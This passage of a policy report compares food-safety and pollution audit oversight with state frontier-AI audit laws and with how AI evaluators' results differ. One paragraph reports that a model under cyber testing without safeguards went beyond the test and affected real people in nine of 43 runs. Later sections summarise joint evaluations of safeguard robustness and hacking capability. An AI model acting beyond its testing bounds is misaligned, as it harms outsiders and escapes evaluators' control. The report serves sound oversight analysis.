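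Congress requires the inspector general to audit the program at least every three years. In the July 2025 report, auditors found that FSIS had followed the 2008 law on eligibility, payments, oversight and coordination with other agencies. Their one complaint was that FSIS still relied on a 2004 financial directive, which omitted the program and its 60 percent rate and included instructions for states to use an obsolete form. FSIS had still paid the right amounts. It blamed staff turnover and changing priorities for the delay in updating the directive and promised a new one by the end of March 2026.

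This is good news about how the program is administered, but the audit was limited. The auditors tested a random selection of nine plants in seven states and relied largely on reports, financial records and interviews. They were checking whether FSIS had obeyed the law, so the report doesn't show whether state inspectors catch as much as federal ones would. Repeated audits do seem to produce corrections, though. In 2019 the same office recommended that federal coordinators document their plant visits properly. FSIS changed its policy in 2021, and the 2025 auditors confirmed the change.

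### Equivalence clauses in AI law

California, New York and Illinois have each written a test of equivalence into their frontier AI laws. Under these laws, a state agency decides whether a federal rule is good enough, the reverse of meat inspection, where the federal agency FSIS judges state programs.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the structure that the three clauses share. The agency identifies federal laws, regulations or guidance that are "substantially equivalent" to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer may declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. As long as it follows that rule, the state treats it as complying with the matching state duties. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

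The California and New York clauses cover only the reporting of critical safety incidents. The Illinois clause also covers the duties connected with a developer's safety framework and the annual audit, but it applies only if the federal rule requires third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the other two clauses have no such condition.

In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency makes the decision after consulting the attorney general. Under the act, which the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2026, the federal rule must meet every one of these conditions:

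- Its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. It does not have to send the reports to Illinois.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways that are substantially equivalent to the act.
- It requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

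The last condition may require a federal audit to be broader than the Illinois one to count as equivalent to it, because the state's own audit doesn't cover incident reporting. The act also orders the agency to designate "one or more" federal rules, but there seems to be nothing suitable yet. The voluntary federal tests don't require an independent audit.

Even a perfect match would be only on paper, because the Illinois conditions concern what a federal rule requires, which is roughly what the first of the FDA's ten standards covers. They don't require anyone to find out whether federal officials have trained staff, enforce the rule or check the auditors. The agency must update its guidance if a rule stops meeting the conditions, but a rule could still meet them without being enforced. As a partial remedy, the Illinois attorney general can sue a developer that declares it will follow a federal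 rule and then breaks it, but someone in Illinois would first have to learn of the breach.

The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that these clauses also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law has implicitly displaced the state laws, because a developer could satisfy both at once. That would help the states keep their laws, but it would not help them rely on one another.

None of the three clauses lets a state accept another state's audit. Even if California someday required an audit as demanding as the Illinois one, a developer could not use these clauses to satisfy both states with a single report. An auditor could reuse much of the work, but each state would make its own decision about the result. A European assessment doesn't qualify either. A separate Illinois bill proposed letting a developer with a similar safety protocol meet some of its duties by agreeing to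 follow safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, but SB 315 has no such provision.

### Two states with different thresholds

States already set different deadlines for reporting incidents: 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois and New York. If Congress set a federal deadline of 10 days, California could accept it as stricter than its own, but Illinois and New York would have good reason to refuse, and the developer would still have to report to them separately. One report could serve all three states only if the federal deadline were about 72 hours or less, to match the strictest states.

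It is harder to handle a difference in how large a risk must be to count as catastrophic. MultiState (2025) puts California's threshold at about 50 people or $1 billion in damage, the same as in Illinois, so the example here is an invented state, Franklin. Its law matches the Illinois act except that it treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 10 people or do more than $100 million in damage.

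Tamarack, the invented developer from the previous section, finds that its model could attack a hospital network without human oversight. It estimates that an attack might kill 20 people and cost $200 million. In Franklin this is a catastrophic risk, and the company's framework has to address it. In Illinois the risk falls below both thresholds, so Tamarack may leave it out of its framework there, and the Illinois auditor could issue a clean report without examining it.

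Under an "at least equal to" test, Franklin should reject the Illinois audit, because even superb work on larger risks does not protect Franklin from this one. Illinois could accept Franklin's audit, however, because any incident that harms more than 50 people also harms more than 10. Franklin could still avoid a complete second audit by accepting the Illinois report with a supplement on the smaller risks.

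Under "same as", neither state could accept the other's audit, even though Franklin's is stricter. One state would have to change its threshold, or both would have to adopt a federal one. That could mean less protection in Franklin or more work for developers in Illinois. But a clean report would then mean the same thing in both states.

Now suppose Congress requires audits with a threshold of 25 people and $250 million, and Franklin has copied the Illinois interoperability clause. Illinois would probably accept the federal rule. An official reading the clause literally might object that the condition about mitigating risk requires "substantially equivalent" methods without adding "or stricter", but a rule that covers every risk Illinois is concerned about ought to pass. Franklin's decision is harder because the federal audit could miss the hospital attack. Its agency would have to decide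 whether that gap is small enough for the federal rule to count as "substantially" equivalent, and the clause provides no way to measure the gap.

| Audit on offer | "At least equal to" | "Same as" | Illinois-style clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, offered to Franklin | Fails; misses smaller risks | Fails | Not eligible |
| Franklin audit, offered to Illinois | Passes | Fails, though stricter | Not eligible |
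| Federal audit, offered to Illinois | Passes | Fails | Probably passes |
| Federal audit, offered to Franklin | Fails; misses some smaller risks | Fails | Doubtful |

"At least equal to" seems the better test for deciding whether to accept someone else's audit, since it doesn't penalize a state for being stricter. But two audits that both meet this minimum can still be hard to compare. Franklin's auditor might list three catastrophic risks for a model where the Illinois auditor lists one, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model is more dangerous in Franklin. States could avoid some of this confusion, without agreeing on a threshold for catastrophic risk, by requiring auditors to report the developer's estimate of deaths and damage for each risk it assessed, including those below the threshold. Each state could then apply its own threshold to the same figures, although the estimates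 would often be very uncertain.

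## Testing whether inspectors and auditors are competent

A state can meet all ten of the FDA's standards and still employ an inspector who overlooks a contaminated drain. To check an inspector's competence, someone has to watch the inspector at work in a plant. The FDA sets the rules for these audits in Staff Manual Guide 8076, revised in July 2025, which describes its State Inspection Contract Audit Program. The guide also provides for verification audits, in which another person accompanies and rates the auditor.

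### Becoming an auditor

Auditors are experienced inspectors with extra training. Those who audit human food inspections take the FDA's State Food Contract Audit Course, and those who audit animal food inspections take a separate course. They also need training specific to the program, any courses the contract lists, and experience inspecting the same kind of plant.

The trainee then makes two supervised visits. On the first, the training audit, the trainee watches a qualified auditor rate an inspector. On the second, the verification audit, the trainee rates the inspector and fills in the form while the qualified auditor rates the trainee. The inspector's supervisor may not attend either visit. An auditor who later wants to cover a specialty such as seafood must pass another verification audit in that specialty but doesn't have to repeat the training audit.

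FDA's *Instructions for Conducting Joint Audit Inspections, Verification Audits for State Auditors* (2024) lists what the verifier looks for. The state auditor should understand the program's purpose and legal powers, have the necessary skills, cover the critical areas, choose a suitable product to examine, recognize significant violations, tell managers when something needs fixing at once, and explain findings clearly. A rating of "needs improvement" on any of these means the audit fails.

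The list doesn't mention noticing another person's mistakes, which is the auditor's main job, perhaps because the FDA also uses it for some inspectors. The guide partly makes up for this by requiring a state that audits its own inspectors to have a procedure for retraining and rechecking any auditor who fails to recognize poor work.

### A day with an auditor

The auditor and the inspector agree on a date, meet before the visit and review the plant's file. Inside the plant, the auditor follows the inspector. Under FDA's *Instructions for Evaluating Contract Inspections* (2024), the auditor may ask open questions, such as what the inspector is looking for in a set of records, but may not pursue separate leads or help with the inspection. If the inspector asks for guidance, the auditor declines and encourages the inspector to carry on as if alone.

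Just before the closing meeting with the plant's managers, the auditor asks the inspector to list the violations. If the list omits a significant one that affects product safety, the auditor brings it up then, so that the managers still hear about it. If a real danger to public health arises that the inspector can't handle, the auditor stops the audit and leaves the building. The two can then go back in and inspect the plant together. Otherwise the auditor saves all advice for the end, so that the rating doesn't partly reflect the auditor's help.

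The agreed date is a weakness because a careless inspector can be careful for a day. An inspector audit is therefore better evidence of someone's ability than of their usual work. The FDA does try to make the audit demanding. It asks schedulers to choose the most complex type of inspection the person carries out and to rotate among specialties from one audit to the next.

### Two acceptable audits every 36 months

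Everyone who inspects human or animal food plants under contract needs at least two acceptable audits every 36 months. State auditors need two verification audits in the same period, and those who also inspect need two more audits as inspectors.

Before May 2015, the FDA judged states by the number of audits as a percentage of contract inspections. A state that owed seven audits could in principle have watched its best inspector seven times and left a new or weak one unobserved for years. The per-inspector rule prevents this.

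Two visits are still a small sample. Suppose an inspector does substandard work on three visits out of ten, and being watched makes no difference. That inspector has a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of passing both audits. The rule should catch inspectors whose work is consistently poor, but it will often miss those whose work is poor some of the time.

### The 80 percent floor

The auditor's form breaks the inspector's performance into separate items and rates each one "acceptable" or "needs improvement". For each contract year, the FDA pools all the items from a state's audits into one rating:

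rating = acceptable / (acceptable + needs improvement) × 100

A state's rating must be at least 80, which is possible even if one of its inspectors fails every item. Suppose a state has five inspectors, each audited once that year on 20 rated items. If four inspectors are acceptable on every item and the fifth needs improvement on every item, the state has 80 acceptable items and 20 that need improvement. Its rating is 80 / (80 + 20) × 100 = 80, which meets the minimum.

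The rules for individuals deal with this by treating any inspector who scores below 80 percent on an audit as having a performance deficiency, whatever the state's overall rating. The fifth inspector therefore has to stop inspecting. Under the old quota, the state might never have audited that person and could have reported a rating of 100.

The pooled rating also depends heavily on which inspectors are audited that year. Five inspectors need ten acceptable audits in three years, or three or four a year. If auditors watch three of the perfect inspectors this year, the state scores 100. If they watch the failing inspector and two perfect ones next year, it scores 67, although nobody's work has changed. The FDA's policy is to post each state's rating online with the number of inspections and audits, and a reader could easily mistake such a drop for a decline in the inspectors' work.

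Every item counts equally in the formula, so overlooking a source of contamination lowers the state's score as much as explaining a finding badly. Verification audits are stricter, because a single failed factor means the auditor fails.

### Handing the checks over to the states

States take over the job of auditing their inspectors in three phases:

- **Phase I:** FDA staff carry out all the required inspector audits.
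- **Phase II:** the FDA and the state share them.
- **Phase III:** the state carries out all of them.

Phases II and III are optional, and the FDA offers them only for human and animal food contracts. A state applies when it bids for the contract, and both sides sign an agreement. A state needs at least two qualified auditors for Phase III so that they can check each other. If one leaves and can't be replaced, the state finishes the contract year in Phase III and returns to Phase II for the next.

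Even in Phase III, the FDA audits state auditors. Each state auditor has two verification audits every 36 months. FDA staff conduct both in Phase II, but only one in Phase III, where the state conducts the other. If a group of state auditors all drifted into the same bad habit, FDA staff would therefore still have a chance to notice it.

Whoever is responsible for the audits must explain any shortfall in writing within 30 business days of the end of the contract year. The FDA then considers whether to change the state's phase. This is a much milder penalty than canceling the contract, which the FDA might be reluctant to do if it had nobody else to inspect the plants. The FDA's own supervision has also had lapses. The program took much of its present form after the department's inspector general criticized it in 2000.

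### What happens after a failure

Suppose an inspector fails an audit at a juice plant. The agency that conducted the audit notifies the other agency within 10 business days. The inspector stops inspecting juice plants and takes remedial training on the specific faults, possibly at the state's expense. The state then audits the inspector on a visit that isn't part of the FDA contract. After that, the inspector is audited again on a contract inspection and must pass before returning to the work.

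An auditor who fails a verification audit in a specialty loses that specialty, but may keep auditing ordinary inspections if the FDA and the state both agree. The inspector the auditor was rating that day must also be audited again, because the rating is no longer reliable.

If the state as a whole falls below 80 percent, the FDA and the state write a plan that covers the possible causes and the corrections. FDA staff record the corrections in a national system so they can spot problems that recur across states.

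The listed steps don't include going back to plants the inspector has already passed. An inspector who fails an audit in March may have made dozens of visits since the last acceptable audit, and some of those plants may have the same problem the inspector missed.

### Restaurant inspectors in King County

The FDA's program assumes that the auditor knows the right answer. An experiment in King County, Washington, suggests that inspectors often disagree on what it is. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes how the county's health department randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to review one another's work. For 16 weeks, Ho explains elsewhere, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly selected colleague. The pair took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences.

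Two inspectors looking at the same kitchen at the same time disagreed in 60 percent of the inspections. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) adds that they disagreed about major items in the health code, even when they agreed about the risks to food. So the inspectors often differed over how to apply the code. The department used the results to find the most confusing items, write guidance on them and train staff in weekly sessions.

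Ho then compared the two groups on more than 28,000 inspections that staff carried out independently. Peer review raised the number of violations detected and scored by 17 to 19 percent, and it appeared to make inspectors more consistent. This is encouraging because the effect carried over to ordinary inspections, when no colleague was there. The county has since extended peer review to all its food inspectors, who take part every month or two.

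Inspectors who issue more citations aren't necessarily more accurate, though. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau reviews experiments on scientific peer review and finds clearer evidence that interventions change reviewers' behavior than that they improve reviewers' judgment. The same caution seems right for inspectors. The experiment also combined joint visits with new guidance and training, so it can't separate their effects. Large differences between inspectors also remained. When the county designed a public rating for restaurants, it averaged four inspections and compared each restaurant with others in its ZIP code, partly because inspectors mostly work by ZIP code.

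After the rating system took effect, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but a separate team of contractors, who gave restaurants no reports, found no appreciable change in the kitchens. Ho and Elias take this as a sign that the ratings made inspectors more lenient. A state that wants to publish grades from AI audits should probably expect its auditors to face the same pressure to be lenient.

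The 60 percent figure is a problem for the FDA's formula because it means that some of the items an auditor marks "needs improvement" may reflect a difference of opinion. Verification audits help only if the auditors agree with each other, so it would be useful to have two auditors occasionally rate the same inspector separately.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A competent auditor can still produce a bad audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have an outside auditor visit in three seasons, measure their emissions and send a report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules look strict on paper. Each audit team must have four members with relevant degrees, the regulator recertifies teams every two years, and a firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

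*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system had largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had these parts:

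- **Random assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot.
- **Central payment:** a common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the next quarter 40,000, so average pay stayed the same.

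Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

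Some audit firms simultaneously worked under both systems, and the improvement held up when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other. These firms could evidently audit honestly, and they did so more often when the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work. A course or a shadowed visit would not have exposed their dishonest audits, because they would presumably have measured carefully while the examiner was there.

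The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries, and AI audits are very different from smokestack readings. But Illinois has set up the same kind of market for AI developers, in which the company picks and pays its auditor.

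### What the AI laws ask of auditors

The competence test in the Illinois General Assembly's act applies to the audit firm. Read literally, it doesn't require the firm's experts on frontier model safety to work on the audit itself. However, the report must list everyone involved, and a lead auditor must sign it and certify the results. A state could use those names to keep a record for each person, as the FDA does for inspectors, but it would need observations to record.

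Neither California's registry of auditors nor its IVO status involves watching anyone work. An early version of the registry bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have required auditors to file procedures detailed enough for a third party to assess whether their audits followed industry standards. An observer would need a document like that, because it's hard to judge an auditor's work without knowing what they set out to do.

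It isn't obvious who could observe AI auditors. When the FDA starts working with a new state, it can send its own experienced investigators. Business groups opposing the registry bill called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. They had a motive to say so, but a regulator would have to hire people to judge the auditors from the same small pool as the audit firms.

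The same analysis describes a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. Under the bill, a federal center would license IVOs, set their qualifications, review their audit results and suspend those that broke the rules. That would be a real improvement on letting IVOs declare themselves competent. But a reviewer who sees only the finished report, like one who reads only an inspector's paperwork, can't see what the auditor failed to try.

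States could begin in phases, as the FDA did. At first, one well-staffed government team could shadow auditors on behalf of several states. Once enough auditors had qualified, they could carry out some of the verification audits, with the government team still doing at least one of every two. Leaving all of them to other audit firms would be risky, because the firms compete for the same clients and might mark a rival down, or go easy in the hope of the same treatment later. Some researchers have proposed a permanent "auditor of auditors" for this work.

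### Shadowing a model evaluation

Suppose an auditor is testing whether a new model from Tamarack, the invented developer, can break into hospital software. An observer would begin with the auditor's plan, then watch the auditor choose the tasks, decide which tools the model may use, and set the number of attempts and the time for each. These choices matter because a model that fails with no tools and ten minutes might succeed with a code editor and a night to work.

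The FDA's rules for shadowing would work quite well for AI audits. The observer could ask the auditor, "What would convince you that the model can do more than this?" but shouldn't suggest a better prompt. Before the auditor met Tamarack's managers, the observer would ask for a list of findings and bring up any serious danger the auditor had missed. Everyone would stop if the test began to affect a real hospital's network.

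Much of a model evaluation runs automatically, so the observer would spend more time reading logs than watching the evaluator work. This is an advantage over food inspection, because evaluators can review an unchanged transcript the next morning, when a kitchen would already have changed. Two evaluators could separately score the same 200 transcripts, as the King County pairs scored the same kitchens, and easily find out how often they disagree. But the transcripts would not show whether a more skillful evaluator could have gotten the model to do more.

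The Illinois act's access rules cover the auditor but don't mention observers, so an observer would probably need the company's consent or a change in the law to get access.

### Repeating the test

A back-check on an AI auditor would need a second team, which someone other than the developer should choose. Tamarack would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, with the same settings and safeguards, because a later version could behave differently. As in Gujarat, the auditor should know how likely a back-check is but not which tests the second team will repeat.

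The results will never match exactly, since a model can respond differently each time. Say the auditor reports that the model broke in on 24 of 200 attempts, or 12 percent. If the second team gets 15 percent, the difference could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points. If it gets 30 percent, the gap is more than four standard errors, and somebody has to explain it. (This treats the attempts as independent. Repeated attempts at a handful of tasks would tell the teams less.)

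Rerunning the auditor's own test can expose mistakes and invented results, but a weak test will miss the same problems again. In some of the repeats, the second team should therefore design its own test, using the same amount of time and computing power as the auditor. If the second team found much more, the difference would probably be due to the auditor's methods.

An overseer could also plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With Tamarack's consent, an overseer could remove a required test result from the company's files and see whether the auditor noticed. This checks attention to records more than skill at testing models, but unlike the King County inspections, it has a known right answer.

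All this would be expensive for each audit, though perhaps not in total. If eight developers needed an Illinois audit each year, back-checking a fifth of the audits would mean repeating one or two. Under the FDA's rule, a lead auditor who handled one audit a year would have two of every three observed. That is a much larger share than for a food inspector, who makes many visits between observed ones.

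Auditors' financial dependence on developers is harder to address. Illinois bars fees that depend on the findings, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, and the act doesn't limit how long an auditor may keep a client. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would resemble Gujarat's common fund. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult while only a few firms are qualified, especially if some also consult for developers.

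### Is 36 months too slow?

One objection is that AI methods change much faster than food inspection. An evaluator who was last certified when the job meant questioning a chatbot may now have to test a system that works on its own for hours. The certificate would be nearly useless for the new task, and it could do harm if a state relied on it.

The objection is right about fixed schedules, but the FDA also requires a new verification audit before a qualified auditor starts auditing seafood, however recent the last one was. AI auditors could face the same rule when they take up a new kind of evaluation, such as tests of agents that use software tools or tests for a new category of risk. The rule would have to apply only when the method changes, because requiring a new verification audit for every new model would keep the observers permanently busy.

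Some of an auditor's work changes slowly, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, interviewing staff who may be guarded, and tracing a decision through company records. An audit under the Illinois act consists largely of this work, so two observed audits in three years might be a reasonable minimum there. For model evaluations, two would be far too few without the extra checks on new methods. Back-checks don't depend on a cycle, because a second team can repeat a test within weeks using current methods.

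The criteria for judging auditors need updating too. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have required a review of California's standards at least once a year. The final version has the state convene working groups on standards and on revising its procedures and criteria.

The observers may also fall behind. An FDA investigator with 20 years in seafood plants is likely to know more than the state inspector being watched, but an auditor who invented a new way of testing AI agents may well understand it better than anyone else. For the newest methods, King County's arrangement is probably a better model than the FDA's. Two evaluators of similar standing score the same evidence separately, and each has to explain any difference to the other.

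## Getting comparable results from different AI evaluators

Two skilled evaluators can test the same AI model and report different numbers. One may have given the model more time, or counted a half-finished answer as a success. Food laboratories have the same problem when they test samples of cheese and ground beef, and they have developed ways to handle it.

### How food laboratories check one another

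A food laboratory normally starts with a validated method, a written procedure that other scientists have tested on samples with known contents. Those tests show how little of a contaminant the method can detect, how often it gives a false alarm, and how much results vary between laboratories. A method for finding *Listeria* in cheese specifies the sample size, broth, temperature and incubation time, so laboratories in Ohio and Oregon follow nearly the same procedure.

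To accredit a laboratory, an outside accreditation body sends assessors to check its staff, equipment, records and methods against the international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation applies only to listed tests, so a laboratory accredited to test for *Listeria* can't claim accreditation for pesticide tests. The laboratory must also estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and, where it can, compare its results with those of other laboratories.

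The usual way to make that comparison is a proficiency test. An organizer prepares one uniform batch of ground beef, adds a known amount of a contaminant, and sends a portion to every laboratory. Each one reports its result without knowing the answer, and the organizer turns it into a score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores beyond 3 in either direction has to find out what went wrong. Suppose the assigned value is 1 milligram per kilogram and the standard deviation is 0.16. A laboratory that reports 1.2 scores 1.25, which is satisfactory, while one that reports 1.6 scores 3.75 and has to investigate.

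The 0.16 matters as much as the assigned value. It reflects how much results from competent laboratories normally differ, which an old rule of thumb in food chemistry puts at about 16 percent for a substance at one part per million. AI evaluators have no such figure, so when two of them differ by 8 points, nobody can say whether that is normal for competent work.

AI evaluators have one advantage over food inspectors, which is that they can all test identical copies of a model's weights, while samples from a batch of beef are never perfectly uniform.

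### What makes two evaluations differ

Identical weights don't guarantee identical tests, because evaluators still have to make many choices:

- The model version. A developer may update a model without changing its name, and a compressed copy of an open model can behave differently from the original.
- The level of access. One evaluator may see only the model's answers, while another can also read its reasoning or examine its internal workings.
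- The prompts and tools. Worked examples, instructions and a code editor can all raise a score.
- The computing budget. A low limit on the amount of text a model may produce can cut it off before it finishes.
- The number of attempts. If a model solves a task on 30 percent of attempts, an evaluator who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. An evaluator who allows ten and counts any success will record one about 97 percent of the time.
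- The grading. People and automated graders may disagree about what counts as success, or as harm.
- The safeguards. A model that refuses to write malicious code with its safeguards on may write it with them off.

The environment in which evaluators test a model can change what they find. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An evaluator who tested the same model without internet access would have seen no real-world harm and could honestly have written a more reassuring report.

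Evaluators can reasonably test a model with or without its safeguards. Testing without them shows what someone who stole the weights could do, while testing with them shows what an ordinary customer could do. A regulator will learn very little from comparing the results of one kind of test with those of the other.

### Three rounds of joint testing

The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from a network of government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement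 and evaluations driven forward*.

The first round, in the fall of 2024, came closest to a proficiency test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on a public set of grade-school math problems. All three first showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than 5 points. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from Singapore's institute (SG AISI), explains that the teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its final answer. Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

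On a reading-comprehension test, debugging could not remove the gap between the teams' scores because they had deliberately used different prompts. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning its prompts. It got 82.7 out of 100. The British team gave basic instructions and got 73.3, and the Singaporean team, which added four worked examples, got 77.5. The British score may be a fair estimate of what a casual user gets from the model. The American approach seems more relevant to testing for dangerous capabilities, since a determined criminal would also tune the prompts.

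The second round, in 2025, tested whether models' refusals of harmful requests hold up in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers languages including Cantonese, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). An AI model graded the answers and human annotators checked the grades. In Kiswahili the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points, so an evaluator's conclusion about the safety of open models in that language would have depended heavily on which model it tested.

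The third round, also in 2025, moved on to AI agents that use software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of private information, led by Singapore, and another on hacking, led by UK AISI. The network does not appear to have published a fourth round.

In the fraud and leakage part, two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A model passed a task by behaving safely, for instance by refusing to find a fake passport. The larger model passed about 46 percent of the time on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. Both people and two other models judged the results. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful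 task but paused to ask a question, people marked a failure, while some AI judges marked a pass because the agent had not finished.

Human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The chapters also report different pass rates for the larger model in English, with 57.1 percent in the Canadian institute's chapter and 60 percent in the French institute's. That gap would arise if one chapter counted eight tasks that nobody could assess and the other left them out.

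The same score could also mean different things. The smaller model resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team thinks this was because it was worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

In the hacking part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 security puzzles from two public collections, with ten attempts at each. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles mattered most. On one collection the models succeeded on roughly 57 and 68 percent of attempts, and on the other on about 8 and 11 percent. Doubling the limit on text from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short chunks of text) barely helped. More randomness in the choice of words, a setting called temperature, hurt one model and not the other. (The detailed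 results identify the affected model as "Model E", although the closing summary names the other one.)

Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on the success rate, which is surprising given the first round's results. But the institutes tried only two alternative prompts, and the models got around a missing tool by running the same commands through another. Stronger models and bigger changes could easily produce a different result.

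Broken test environments may have caused many of the failures. Signs of them appeared in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts on the easier collection and 13 percent of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, and that mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. Two evaluators whose environments were broken in different ways would report different capabilities for the same model, and both would underestimate it.

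The later rounds are good evidence on how settings and graders affect a result, but they provide little evidence on whether institutes agree. Singapore ran the main tests in the second round and in the fraud and leakage part of the third, and the hacking part compared settings rather than institutes. The evidence on agreement therefore comes mostly from three institutes, one 2024 model and two easy public tests. Even on those tests, the institutes needed weekly meetings and one another's code to resolve the differences in their math scores. A state with only the final report from another state's auditor could not have found the problem.

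In July 2026 the network published some of what it had learned as its first best-practice guidance, which asks evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreeing on such things should make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance builds on a NIST document, and NIST (2026) had said in February that the network's early consensus reflected many of its own center's efforts, so American and foreign evaluators should at least start from similar advice. The guidance covers only existing automated tests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the guidance leaves out, including tests of agents, deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a human.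 A regulator worried about a cyberattack or a biological weapon would want those tests most.

### When 52 percent and 44 percent are the same result

Suppose two states each have an evaluator test whether a new model from Tamarack, the invented developer, can break into hospital software. Both states impose extra duties for any model that succeeds on at least 50 percent of tasks. (No current state law has a threshold like this.) Each evaluator draws 200 tasks from the same large pool and allows one attempt at each. The first counts 104 successes, or 52 percent, and the second counts 88, or 44 percent, so the extra duties apply only in the first state.

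The standard error of the difference, which measures how large a gap chance typically produces, is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. The 8-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors. If both evaluators were measuring the same underlying success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this big about one time in nine. The two results are quite compatible, and together they suggest a rate of about 48 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 43 to 53.

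If the true rate were 48 percent, even two flawless evaluators, each using a separate set of 200 tasks, would get results on opposite sides of the threshold about four times in ten.

Using the same tasks helps, and so does repeating them. How much depends on how consistent the model is. On the easier collection of security puzzles in the joint tests, about half of the puzzles had mixed results, with the model succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. So suppose that out of every 200 hospital tasks, Tamarack's model always solves 46, never solves 54, and has an even chance on the remaining 100. The standard error of the difference between the two evaluators, in percentage points, would then be:

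| | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Same tasks | 3.5 | 1.6 |

If two evaluators ran the same tasks five times each, an 8-point gap would be five standard errors, far too large for chance, so they would know that their methods differed. They could compare their logs to find the tasks on which one usually succeeded and the other usually failed, then look for the reason, as the three institutes did with the math problems. Five runs also seems a sensible starting number, because Seah and colleagues found that further runs reduced the uncertainty little.

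Two evaluators can still agree on a number that is wrong. If the 200 shared tasks are a little harder than the rest of the pool, both evaluators will report a number that is too low, and extra runs will only make them more confident in it. In this example, the choice of tasks alone could easily put them both off by 2 or 3 points. Shared tasks are the best way to find out whether two evaluators work alike, but deciding whether a model is over a legal threshold takes more tasks.

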